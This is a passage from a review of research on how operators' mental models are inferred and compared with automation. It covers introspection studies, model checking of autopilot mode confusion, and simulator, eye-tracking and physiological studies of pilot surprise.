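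*On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) applies similar doubts to people who control machines. One common method was to assume a mental model, calculate how well a person with that model would perform, and adjust the model until the calculation matched the person's actual results. If the researcher can assume that the person understands the machine perfectly, only one model is possible, and an engineer can derive it from the machine. But there are infinitely many imperfect models, so a good match in overall performance doesn't show that the person has the particular misunderstanding the researcher assumed. This is a problem for research on conflict, where the imperfect models are usually the ones of interest.

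Experiments that compare groups have a similar weakness. Rouse and Morris describe a study in which Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens trained some people to control a system by hand and others to monitor it under automatic control. The manually trained group was better at monitoring it afterwards. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the groups had learned to use different information and so had different mental models. The result is good evidence of a difference, but Rouse and Morris point out that such experiments give only indirect clues about the models' form and structure.

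According to Rouse and Morris, inferences about people's mental models from their performance are more accurate when a task leaves them little choice. Someone keeping a fast vehicle on course must adapt to the vehicle or fail, so an engineer can work out much of what that person must have learned. A person supervising a plant has more freedom to choose when and how much to intervene. Automation tends to take over the tightly constrained work and leave people with work that allows more choice, so their behaviour reveals less about their mental models.

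Habit further weakens the link between behaviour and belief. Donald Norman found that calculator users kept making keystrokes they knew were unnecessary, even after they had adopted a better mental model. An observer who watched only the keystrokes would have concluded that the users still thought they were needed.

### What people can report about themselves

Asking people to explain ambiguous behaviour may not reveal what they believe. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people often can't say what caused their own judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked.

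A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows shows where the wrong answers may come from. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. The researchers could calculate the real influence by comparing the ratings of readers who had seen a detail with those of readers who hadn't. Another group guessed how such details would affect them without reading a file.

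| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation between readers' reports and real effects | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and the observers' guesses about it were just as accurate, correlating 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on common theories about what affects a judgement, which happen to be accurate for judgements of intelligence. They propose that a report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Researchers could apply this test to operators by secretly varying a detail such as the size of the HOLD label, then comparing the operators' accounts of its effect with guesses from colleagues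 who never saw the screen.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies also do not rule out that people could be accurate, for instance if a researcher interrupted them at the moment of judgement and told them what to watch for.

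The studies also concern the causes of a judgement more than its content. The shoppers could say which pair of stockings they preferred, but they didn't know why. Similarly, the tank operator may construct a plausible story if asked "Why did you leave the inlet open?" It is usually easier for the operator to answer "What do you think is happening in the tank?", because that only requires reporting a conclusion.

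Even a conclusion can be hard to remember later. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions and then shifted towards the view in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinions and noticed no change. An operator who has since seen the oil on the ground might have the same trouble remembering how likely an overflow had seemed.

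K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who had started to set out their views by 1980, offer the best-known defence of verbal reports. They give more weight to what people say while they work than to later answers about their reasons. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) contrast thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thoughts. An operator who mutters "still climbing, must be that gauge again" reveals an interpretation without having to justify it. This defence depends on the assumptions that the words reflect what the operator is attending to and that talking doesn't change how the operator works. Researchers can test the second assumption by comparing people who think aloud with a group that does the same task in silence.

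The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Rouse and Morris, who cite both sides, accept that thinking aloud can show what people are thinking about but doubt that it shows how they process the information. Thinking aloud also misses whatever people can't put into words. Rouse and Morris mention air traffic controllers who had difficulty describing their "picture" of the traffic, and process operators whose accounts of what they would do differed from what they did. They also conjecture that measuring a mental model precisely tends to change it. For example, asking the tank operator which mode the controller is in may prompt the operator to check the label.

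Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treated this debate as typical of the polarized positions on introspection. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no experimental research programme was continuing its work. Jäkel and Schreiber, in *Introspection in Problem Solving*, argue that problem-solving researchers should embrace introspection instead of dismissing it. Their advice seems right for a researcher who wants to know what an operator believes, as long as the researcher asks about the tank and asks early.

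### Do "complacency" and "situation awareness" explain anything?

Accident reports and research papers often use a general term to link what a person did to what they believed. An investigator might say that the tank operator missed the HOLD label because of complacency, which usually means trusting a machine too much and checking it too little, or because of a loss of situation awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, call such concepts folk models and object that they replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into measurable parts. They also argue that no evidence can refute folk models and that people extend them to situations they were never intended for.

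If the missed label at the tank is the only evidence that the operator was complacent, then explaining the miss by complacency is circular. Had the operator noticed the label, the same investigator could have praised the operator's vigilance, and neither outcome would have counted against the concept of complacency.

In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against this criticism. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, aided by computer models. They also argued that the concepts are falsifiable and distinct from performance. On their account, situation awareness is a continuing diagnosis of a changing situation. An operator can diagnose the situation correctly and still choose badly, or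 diagnose it wrongly and get a good result by luck.

In simulated air combat, pilots with poor awareness of the tactical situation sometimes had both a low workload and poor results, because they didn't realise they should be working harder. Someone who measured only workload might have thought the pilots were coping well.

The defence is convincing when researchers measure awareness separately from the outcome it is supposed to explain. They could pause a simulation just after the controller switches to hold, ask each operator which mode is active, and predict that those who answer wrongly will take longer to react at 4.8 metres. Because that prediction could fail, the explanation wouldn't be circular, although its value would still depend on how well the questions measured awareness. To measure complacency in a similar way, researchers would need a standard for how often a careful operator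 would check the label and a record of how often the operator being studied checked it. If an investigator infers either state from the overflow itself, Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still applies.

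## Formal models that compare the machine with the user's picture of it

Two operators who understand "hold" differently may behave identically until some event leads them to act differently. Computer scientists can look for such events without observing anyone. They describe the machine as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and the user's mental model as a second, usually smaller set. A program then searches for a sequence of events after which the two models no longer match.

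Suppose an operator has never noticed the hold mode of the tank's controller, so their mental model has only automatic and manual modes. The controller and the mental model both start in automatic. When the controller classes a reading as a sensor fault, it switches to hold, but the mental model stays in automatic. When the gauge reaches 4.8 metres, the valve should close according to the mental model, but the real valve stays open.

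To find this sequence, the program keeps a list of pairs, each with one state of the machine and one state of the mental model. It tries every possible event from every pair and adds each new pair to the list, along with the events that led to it. Three modes on one side and two on the other give at most six pairs, so the search has to end. If a pair breaks a condition the researcher set, the program prints the events that led to that pair. This kind of exhaustive search is called model checking, and engineers also use it to find errors in computer hardware and communication protocols.

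Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied the method to an autopilot. A test pilot in a simulator is more realistic than a list of rules but can try only a small fraction of what might happen. Rushby argues that searching all of a simplified model generally finds more problems than searching part of the real system. But the evidence for this comes from hardware and protocols, and may not carry over when the simplified part is a person.

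### The altitude-capture example

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer reported the incident in 1995 as one of five cases in which an aircraft departed from its assigned altitude.

The crew had to climb from 2,100 feet to 5,000 and level off. The captain entered the new altitude, which armed altitude capture, the function that makes the autopilot level off at the selected altitude. If capture is not armed, the aircraft may climb past that altitude.

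Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode, shown as ALT CAP, and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to set a faster climb. This returned the autopilot to an ordinary climb, which now had no upper limit. The only warning that this could happen was that a display window had changed from "ALT" to blank. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The captain intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

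Rushby described the autopilot with two variables. One is the mode that controls vertical movement, which can be a climb at a set vertical speed, a climb at a set airspeed, ALT CAP or altitude hold. The other is whether capture is armed. The model leaves out the actual altitude and includes only the events of nearing the selected altitude and reaching it.

The pilot's mental model needs one variable, which is whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. Pressing the capture button turns this expectation on or off, and arriving turns it off. Coming near the altitude has no effect, because the mental model has no separate levelling-off stage. The autopilot and the mental model agree as long as

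$$\text{pilot expects a stop} \iff (\text{capture is armed or the mode is ALT CAP}).$$

Rushby used a search program called Murphi, which found a violation in 0.24 seconds:

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Will the autopilot stop the climb? | Does the pilot expect a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
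| Aircraft comes near the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

This is essentially what happened in the simulator. The captain's remark also fits the mental model. Capture had armed, but someone who didn't know it could disarm by itself would naturally conclude that it had never armed. Still, a captain who fully understood ALT CAP might have turned the wheel too, since a tenth of a second is too short to notice a change on a display. The incident confirms that the design has the problem the program found, but it doesn't show whether the captain didn't know how the mode worked or just didn't have time to notice the change.

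### Repairing the design

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had analysed the same case by hand in 1997. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude, so that turning the wheel would change the rate of climb without removing the limit. When Rushby added this change to the model, the program found a new mismatch, in which a pilot who pressed the altitude-hold button during the climb would disarm capture without expecting to.

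Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold only suspended capture, but the program found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling-off would expect the climb to continue, but the aircraft would level off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button in ALT CAP. The program checked all seven states that the model could reach and found no mismatches.

However, the last repair also changed the mental model. Rushby wrote the autopilot and the mental model as a single set of rules, so the condition that disables the button also stops a press from changing the pilot's expectation. A real pilot who didn't know about this condition could still press the button, expect to keep climbing and be surprised. The successful result therefore assumes that the pilot knows about the levelling-off stage, which the original mental model left out. Bredereke and Lankenau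 (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, favour tools that keep the two descriptions separate, which would make such an assumption easier to spot.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose expectation could flip at any moment. If a light showed whether capture was armed and the pilot checked it before acting, the program found no mismatch after any of this pilot's actions. But the model treats checking and acting as one step, so the autopilot can't change mode between them. In Palmer's simulator, the mode changed just before the captain turned the wheel.

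### How simple a mental model can be

A user's mental model has to be simpler than the machine to be useful, so many differences between them are harmless. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal way to find the harmful ones. They combine the machine with the user's model and search for situations in which the model gives the wrong mode, leaves out a change that the user can trigger, or includes a change that the machine will not make.

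*Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* (Eom and Lee, 2015) uses a related test for whether two internal states can share a display label. Every action that works in one state must also work in the other, and it must lead from both to states that can themselves share a label. At the tank, automatic and hold fail this test because entering a lower target level works only in automatic. If hold had separate internal states for a stuck gauge and a drifting gauge, and both responded identically to every button, one label would be enough.

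Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed or at a set distance behind the car in front. Eom and Lee describe six internal states in a typical system: off, armed, cancelled, override, speed control and gap control. Some manufacturers show the driver only off, standby and active. "Standby" covers both armed and cancelled, so the driver can't tell from the display whether to press "set", which starts an armed system, or "resume", which returns a cancelled one to its earlier speed.

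Designers can split the label or change the machine so that the driver no longer needs the distinction. Splitting labels removes mismatches from the formal model but gives the driver more modes to learn. Eom and Lee tried both with drivers in a simulator and found that changing the machine gave a more compact, acceptable, effective and safe interface. They also note that formal methods can't detect a vague display. For example, a label can be logically correct but too small to read.

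A specification may be unclear about what the machine should do. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, found 23 transitions for which a specification did not determine a single outcome, and traced them to three ambiguities. Two systems built to such a specification could behave differently, so a driver who had learned one correctly might be wrong about the other.

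Bredereke and Lankenau relax the requirement that the machine and the mental model match exactly. They require only that the machine never does anything the mental model rules out and never fails to do something the model requires. Someone who dials a phone number and expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone won't be surprised by either. This allows for reasonable uncertainty, but it also means that an operator with no expectations would pass the test. Bredereke and Lankenau recognise that a mental model with many open possibilities is hard to use, but treat this as a separate problem from a wrong model.

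### Design features that invite confusion

In 1997, Leveson and colleagues looked instead for design features that tend to confuse people, which doesn't require a full description of the user's mental model. Their six categories are ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, poor feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. The altitude-capture case has at least two of these, because the autopilot enters ALT CAP by itself and turning the wheel has the side effect of removing the altitude limit.

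Using this approach by hand, Leveson and Palmer found the original problem, but they did not report the altitude-hold problem that their repair introduced. They did warn that the repair might conflict with other design goals. A list of features is probably most useful early on, when engineers can use it to find the parts of a design that need a full search. It can't show whether a particular feature will cause trouble, since many indirect mode changes are harmless.

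Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues blame many new kinds of error on designers who concentrate on how software turns inputs into outputs (*Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*). More recently, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues adapted a broader hazard analysis, which covers interactions among people, software and organisations, to identify sources of mode confusion (*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, 2023).

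### A wheelchair and one of its users

Bredereke and Lankenau count a mismatch between the machine and the user's picture of it as a mode confusion only if it affects safety. They remove details that don't affect safety from the descriptions of both and compare what remains. They also model the user's senses, because people can respond only to what they perceive. This lets them separate four causes of confusion: wrong knowledge of the machine, a wrong judgement about which parts matter for safety, a missed observation, and a lapse in applying a correct model.

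The researchers tested the method on Rolland, a motorised wheelchair that steers around obstacles while its user controls a joystick. Lankenau, who had used the wheelchair extensively, wrote down a mental model of it before the researchers extracted the real rules from the software. The comparison covered about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions.

In the most interesting mismatch, Lankenau's model assumed that the steering returned to straight ahead whenever the wheelchair stopped, but the user could turn the steering while the wheelchair was stationary. This matters because a user with an obstacle directly ahead may need to turn the steering fully before moving off. Lankenau made this mistake despite having seen the source code. In Rushby's example, the researcher supplies the pilot's belief, whereas here the program exposed a mistake in a model that a real user had written down.

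Another mismatch came from the user's limited vision. When the wheelchair turns, its back swings outwards, and the software may brake for an obstacle behind the user. The user sees a clear path and can't explain the braking. The program also found that users feel the joystick move before they feel the wheelchair respond, although Bredereke and Lankenau consider this a minor problem at six kilometres per hour.

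After correcting Lankenau's beliefs about the steering and about what a user can see, Bredereke and Lankenau proved that no mode confusions remained in the model. The proof covers one expert user and holds only as long as that user's mental model stays the same. They also say that the written model probably didn't exactly match Lankenau's actual mental model.

### Where the user models come from

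Researchers can derive a user's mental model from a training manual, interviews or observation. A model based on a manual is relevant to many users, but it describes what they should have learned. Interviews and observation get closer to what an individual believes, but those beliefs change as people learn and forget.

*Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (Javaux, 1998) proposes a way to predict what pilots forget. Javaux analysed 44 rules for changes among four modes of the Boeing 737 autopilot. According to this account, pilots only weakly remember rules that they rarely encounter. They can also forget a condition in a frequently used rule if that condition is almost always true, because they rarely see what happens when it is false.

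For example, the altitude-hold switch normally works whenever a pilot presses it, but not while the autopilot is following the glide slope, a radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Pilots seldom need altitude hold at that point, so they may remember only that the switch works. When the exception comes up, a pilot may keep pressing the switch without success.

Pilots also fill gaps in their knowledge of the autopilot by analogy. Several climb modes automatically switch to a levelling-off mode near the selected altitude. The go-around mode, used when a pilot abandons a landing, does the same only if the target altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft at the start of the go-around and the tail is suitably trimmed. Because these conditions are nearly always met and pilots rarely abandon landings, a pilot may assume that the aircraft will level off as it does in the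 other climb modes, and not check that it does.

Javaux's account explained most, if not all, of the difficulties that instructors or earlier studies had reported. This is weak support, since Javaux already knew about many of them. The stronger evidence is that instructors at the airline Sabena confirmed several problems that Javaux had predicted and nobody had mentioned. But Javaux also used interviews with instructors to estimate how often pilots encountered each rule, and described the results as preliminary.

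Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, combined this account with model checking. They studied an Airbus A320 descending steeply towards a runway after the crew had selected a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing. If the crew extended the flaps too early, the aircraft could exceed the reduced maximum speed that applies with flaps extended. The autopilot's speed protection would then switch to a climb towards the selected altitude. This had happened several times in airline service, and Airbus offered airlines a new design that kept the descent mode and reduced the rate of descent.

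Crow and colleagues first searched the autopilot's rules, without using a mental model, for any case in which a descending aircraft switched to a climb, and they found one. They then added a pilot whose mental model left out this rare switch, and the program reported that the pilot would not expect it. This second result largely follows from the assumption about the pilot. It shows where forgetting the rule would matter, but it isn't independent evidence that pilots forget it.

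Crow and colleagues also describe an attempt to find the minimum that pilots must know. Seven Airbus instructors and test pilots rated the importance of each condition in 268 possible mode changes on the A340 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the researchers proposed dropping conditions rated below 2.5. The experts agreed on some mode changes and differed widely on others. Crow and colleagues suggest using model checking to test whether the remaining knowledge would be enough to operate the aircraft safely.

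### What a mismatch says about real users

A sequence found by the program shows that a person with the specified mental model could be wrong about what the machine will do, but not that anyone has that model. Rushby accepts this limit because the aim is to find poor designs. Rushby has also argued that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately. This is a good reason to fix the design, but finding out what a particular captain believed still requires evidence from that captain.

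The search also doesn't show how often a mismatch occurs, because it doesn't distinguish a sequence that happens on every flight from one that happens once in a career. Some sequences may be physically impossible. For instance, Rushby's rules allow an aircraft to reach an altitude before coming near it, so an engineer has to check each result against the physical world. Finding out how often pilots make the error requires other evidence, such as simulator experiments.

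A proof that no mismatch exists has similar limits. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that formal verification proves properties of "an appropriately scaled model of a system". Rushby's approach also doesn't cover the case where a pilot has the right mental model but fails to recall it under pressure.

These methods also mainly examine the user's beliefs about the machine, so the program would report no mismatch if a tank operator understood the controller but disagreed with it about the gauge. A researcher could add states for the operator's beliefs about the oil, but would first have to find out what the operator believes.

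### Why language models resist the method

Eom and Lee mention cruise-control systems that learn a driver's preferred following distance. Model checking can still handle such a system if engineers wrote the rules for switching between its modes, because the learned distance is only a setting within one mode. A language model has no short list of modes, because learning produces nearly all of its behaviour.

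A language model's next output depends on the text it has received and produced so far. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (fragments of text), there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. That number is finite, but too large for a program to check every text.

Engineers usually deal with large numbers of states by leaving out details. Rushby could replace the exact altitude with "near" because the rule for levelling off depended only on nearness. The developers of a language model didn't write such rules for its behaviour, so they can't easily tell which details of a conversation are safe to ignore. Changing one word in a request might make no difference or change the whole answer.

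The user's side is also hard to model. Bredereke and Lankenau assume that everyone agrees on what the events are, which is reasonable when the event is pressing a button. But when a user asks an AI agent to "clean up the old files", the user may mean "archive them" while the agent takes the same words to mean "delete them". A researcher who records this event as "user requests deletion" has already treated the agent's interpretation as the right one.

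Model checking is easier to apply to the ordinary software around a language model than to the model itself. For example, a coding agent may have only a few permission settings, and a developer could search for cases in which a user who doesn't know about one of them would expect the wrong behaviour. The search could reveal that the agent can delete files without asking, but not that it would interpret "clean up" as an instruction to delete them.

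## Simulator and laboratory experiments on surprise and mode awareness

Model checking can find events that would mislead a person with a particular mental model. Researchers can put real people through such events in a simulator and watch what they do, but must still infer what each person believed.

In an experiment published in 1994, Sarter and Woods tested how well airline pilots understood the flight management system, a computer that stores the planned route and guides the aircraft along it. Twenty pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 and carried out tasks chosen to expose gaps in their knowledge. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of the active mode or not understanding how the system worked. The gaps appeared mainly in unusual situations with little time to think, so a pilot who handled ordinary flights well could have them without knowing it.

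### Looking at a mode without registering it

A mistake in the simulator doesn't show whether the pilot had seen the display that could have prevented it. In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens therefore used an eye tracker to record where pilots looked. Twenty experienced pilots each flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 from San Francisco to Los Angeles for about an hour. The researchers also recorded what the pilots did and tested their knowledge of the automation afterwards. The pilots checked basic information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the mode displays. They often failed to confirm modes they had selected themselves or to notice when the automation changed mode.

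Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe one of the staged problems, which involved the 747's vertical navigation. In path mode, shown as VNAV PTH, the aircraft starts its descent at the planned point. The researchers instead put it into VNAV ALT, which would keep it at its cruising altitude. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent was due. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and couldn't understand why.

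If all four successful pilots looked at the label, then 13 pilots looked at it and only four of them acted. A researcher who treated looking as proof of understanding would probably have been wrong about most of the 13.

A pilot can look at a label without benefiting from it, for example because they are thinking about a complicated radio message or a holiday. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a simulator study in which Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler asked pilots at set times what they were thinking about. When the pilots had more automation and nothing to do, they were more likely to think about unrelated matters than to plan ahead.

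Even people who are concentrating can miss something in plain view. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, almost half of the people following one part of the action in a video failed to notice an unexpected event, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. A pilot who expects to see VNAV PTH might similarly look at VNAV ALT and not notice that the last three letters are different.

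Another pilot might read the label correctly but not know that the aircraft won't descend in that mode. Mumaw and Billman consider both explanations possible for the nine pilots. The knowledge test could help separate them, because a pilot who couldn't explain VNAV ALT after the flight probably hadn't understood it during the flight. A correct explanation is harder to interpret, because the pilot may have missed the label, or may have read it and worked out its meaning only after the aircraft failed to descend.

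An eye tracker is more informative when it shows that somebody did not look. If the tank operator never looks at the HOLD label, they probably don't know that the controller has switched to hold. People can still notice some changes at the edge of their vision, but they notice a moving speed scale more easily this way than a short word.

Researchers often report the percentage of time people spent looking at each display, averaged over a group, but this doesn't show when they looked. An operator could spend 10% of a shift looking at the mode label and still miss a mode change if all of those looks came before it. For research on mode awareness, it is more useful to know whether and how soon each person looked at the label after the mode changed.

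### Expected and unexpected events

Casner and colleagues tested how well pilots' training carried over to unexpected events. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) summarise the experiment in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*. The 18 pilots faced an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilots responded more slowly to surprising events and had more trouble carrying out the correct procedures.

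*Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (Landman, 2019) notes that Casner and colleagues did not report checking whether the supposedly surprising events had surprised the pilots. Landman and colleagues did check this in their own experiment, in which 20 airline pilots each went through the same stall twice. Both times, the simulator produced a tailwind that reduced the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Before one of the stalls, the researchers told the pilot it would happen over a certain landmark.

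Before the surprising stall, the experimenters told the pilot to expect a demonstration of spatial disorientation, a false sense of how the aircraft is moving. They then asked the pilot for a rating on a sickness scale, placed low in the cockpit to draw the pilot's eyes away from the instruments. The stall began about five seconds before the landmark. Half the groups had the surprising stall first, so practice alone could not explain the difference.

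All the pilots had practised stall recovery shortly beforehand, but the proportion who followed the procedure was about 25% lower when the stall was unexpected. They also reported more surprise and confusion. Landman explains this with the idea of a frame, a person's stored knowledge of a kind of situation, including what usually happens and what to do. A person is surprised when an observation doesn't fit the active frame, and then has to adjust the frame or find another one, which takes effort.

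The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, which attributes the pilots' difficulty to interpretation. Diarra and colleagues note that the sickness rating may have harmed performance simply by distracting the pilots. A pilot who looked up and recognised the stall immediately might still have skipped a step in the rush.

In another experiment with expected and unexpected stalls, researchers used eye tracking to look for the cause of such errors. When the stall was expected, every pilot lowered the nose and none reduced engine power. When it was unexpected, some wrongly pulled back the throttle and others failed to lower the nose. According to PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt*, the pilots who pulled back the throttle had spent longer looking at the flight instruments. Those who failed to lower the nose had spent less time looking at the altimeter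 and the instrument that shows the rate of climb or descent.

The researchers suggested that the first group had noticed a problem but misdiagnosed it, while the second might not have noticed one at first. This explanation is plausible, and the researchers needed both the pilots' actions and their eye movements to reach it. It is still a guess about what the pilots thought, because a pilot with no diagnosis could also look at the instruments for a long time while searching for one.

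Landman's experiments on bank angle come closer to revealing what participants believed. Landman misled participants about how far and which way an aircraft was tilted, then asked them to level it. The artificial horizon, an instrument that shows the tilt, was correct, but some participants misread it and moved the controls the wrong way, both in a simulator and in a real aircraft. Because they reacted so quickly, Landman did not attribute the error to their being overwhelmed by surprise. Some took a considerable time to correct it.

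This is a fairly pure case of interpretation conflict because the instrument was correct and in view, but the participants' expectations changed how they read it. The direction in which they rolled the aircraft is good evidence of what they believed, because people trying to level an aircraft roll it away from the side they think it is tilted toward. Pilots sometimes confuse the directions on this instrument even when nothing has misled them, so one wrong movement would prove little. But many more errors among misled participants than among the others would be hard to explain without a false belief about the tilt.

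### What eyes, hearts and brains reveal

Researchers could look for signs of surprise in the body to detect a conflict without waiting for the person to make a mistake. Diarra and colleagues distinguish surprise from startle, a fast reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive, so it can also occur when an expected event doesn't happen, as when the tank's valve stays open at 4.8 metres.

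Eye movements can show that a person has started searching. In *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation*, Dehais, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2015) staged a conflict with the automation for 16 pilots in a motion simulator and found that they searched the displays excessively and inefficiently. Mumaw and Billman describe the measure that Dehais and colleagues used, which compares signs of searching with signs of deeper processing:

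$$\text{explore/exploit ratio} = \frac{\text{rapid eye movements} + \text{short fixations}}{\text{long fixations}}.$$

A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one spot. Short fixations last around 100 milliseconds and long ones more than 240. If the ratio of short to long fixations rises just after the automation does something odd, the pilot has probably noticed a problem, but the ratio doesn't show what the pilot is looking for. Similarly, a tank operator whose eyes dart around the screen may be trying to find out why a valve is open, or may already accept that it is open and be looking for the button to shut it.

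Pupils widen when a person is alert or under stress. Diarra and colleagues link this to noradrenaline, a chemical that a small region of the brainstem releases during surprising and stressful events. Lachlan Kinney and David O'Hare measured the pupils and heart rates of 22 pilots during expected and unexpected engine failures in a simulator. Pupils were wider and heart rates higher when the failure was unexpected, and heart rate rose by about nine beats a minute. After an unexpected failure, 54.5% of the pilots landed safely, and the rest crashed or tried to land on water. No pilot crashed when the failure was expected.

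The unexpected failure clearly made a difference, but we can't tell why from heart rate alone. In other studies, a loud noise by itself raised people's heart rates by 7.5 to 15 beats a minute, a range that includes the rise in Kinney and O'Hare's experiment. So a pilot who had the wrong idea about the engine and one who was only reacting to a bang could show the same rise.

In Landman's stall experiment, heart rate rose by about 14 beats a minute over its resting level whether or not the pilots knew that the stall was coming. Skin conductance, which increases as people sweat, was higher after the unexpected stall. Heart rate seems to have responded mainly to the stall itself, or to the work of recovering from it. An alarm based on heart rate would therefore have gone off even for pilots who correctly expected the stall.

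Brain signals might help detect when people look at something without registering it. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Gouraud and colleagues report that one rhythm, called alpha waves, is stronger at the back of the head when people's minds wander. They interpret this as a sign that the brain is suppressing information from the senses. If alpha waves had been strong when one of the nine pilots looked at VNAV ALT, that would have supported the idea that the pilot hadn't taken it in.

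However, alpha waves also increase when people deliberately focus inwards, so an operator working out how soon the tank would overflow might look much like one daydreaming. Surprising events also tend to produce a larger P3, a brain response that researchers usually average over many repetitions to separate it from other activity. This is a problem for studying an automation surprise, because the person is less surprised the second time it happens.

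Diarra and colleagues argue that combining physiological measures with people's ratings could help separate startle, surprise and stress. At present, the overlap is large, because all three can raise the heart rate, widen the pupils and make a person sweat. But even a perfect measure of surprise would show only that some expectation had failed. The tank example shows how little that may reveal. After the controller has switched to hold at 4.5 metres, four operators might have different beliefs:

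| What the operator believes | When the first surprise comes |
|---|---|
| The controller is still in automatic | At 4.8 metres, when the valve stays open |
| Hold still closes the valve at 4.8 metres | At 4.8 metres, when the valve stays open |
| Hold keeps the oil level steady | Soon after 4.5 metres, when the level keeps rising |
| Hold keeps the valve where it is | The valve causes no surprise |

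A sensor with perfect timing could distinguish the third operator from the first two, but only because a researcher had already worked out what each belief predicts. It could not distinguish the first two from each other. None of these sensors would detect an operator who is wrong and has not yet found out.

The best recent test of how startle and surprise affect thinking is *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), in which 26 professional pilots flew eight short scenarios in a motion simulator. Some events were meant to startle the pilots, such as a lightning strike, and others to surprise them, such as a display going black. While flying, the pilots heard a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. The study used questionnaires instead of body measures,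 and after each scenario the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they had been from 1 to 5.

Pilots responded to the numbers 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point of startle (p = 0.005). Surprise had no significant effect once Chen and colleagues adjusted for startle, the scenario and differences between pilots, and neither startle nor surprise had a significant effect on accuracy. The demands of flying had a larger effect. When an engine failed and the pilots had to correct the aircraft's course, they responded 257 milliseconds more slowly than during a normal take-off, even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for startle and surprise.

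The result for surprise is the important one for research on interpretation conflict. The black display surprised the pilots but barely slowed their responses to the numbers, and the effect soon passed. A pilot's expectations can therefore be wrong without much effect on this kind of task. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too simple to make pilots rethink the situation. In their questionnaire, they also asked whether the event was "consistent with my expectations", but not what those expectations were.

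### Drivers who knew more did not always steer better

Drivers of partly automated cars face a problem similar to the pilots'. The car may stop steering but keep controlling the speed, and the driver has to know which task to take over. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* with 40 drivers aged 39 to 65, who used a driving simulator once a week for three weeks. The automated steering could stop in sharp bends, in fog, in traffic jams and on roads with no lane markings.

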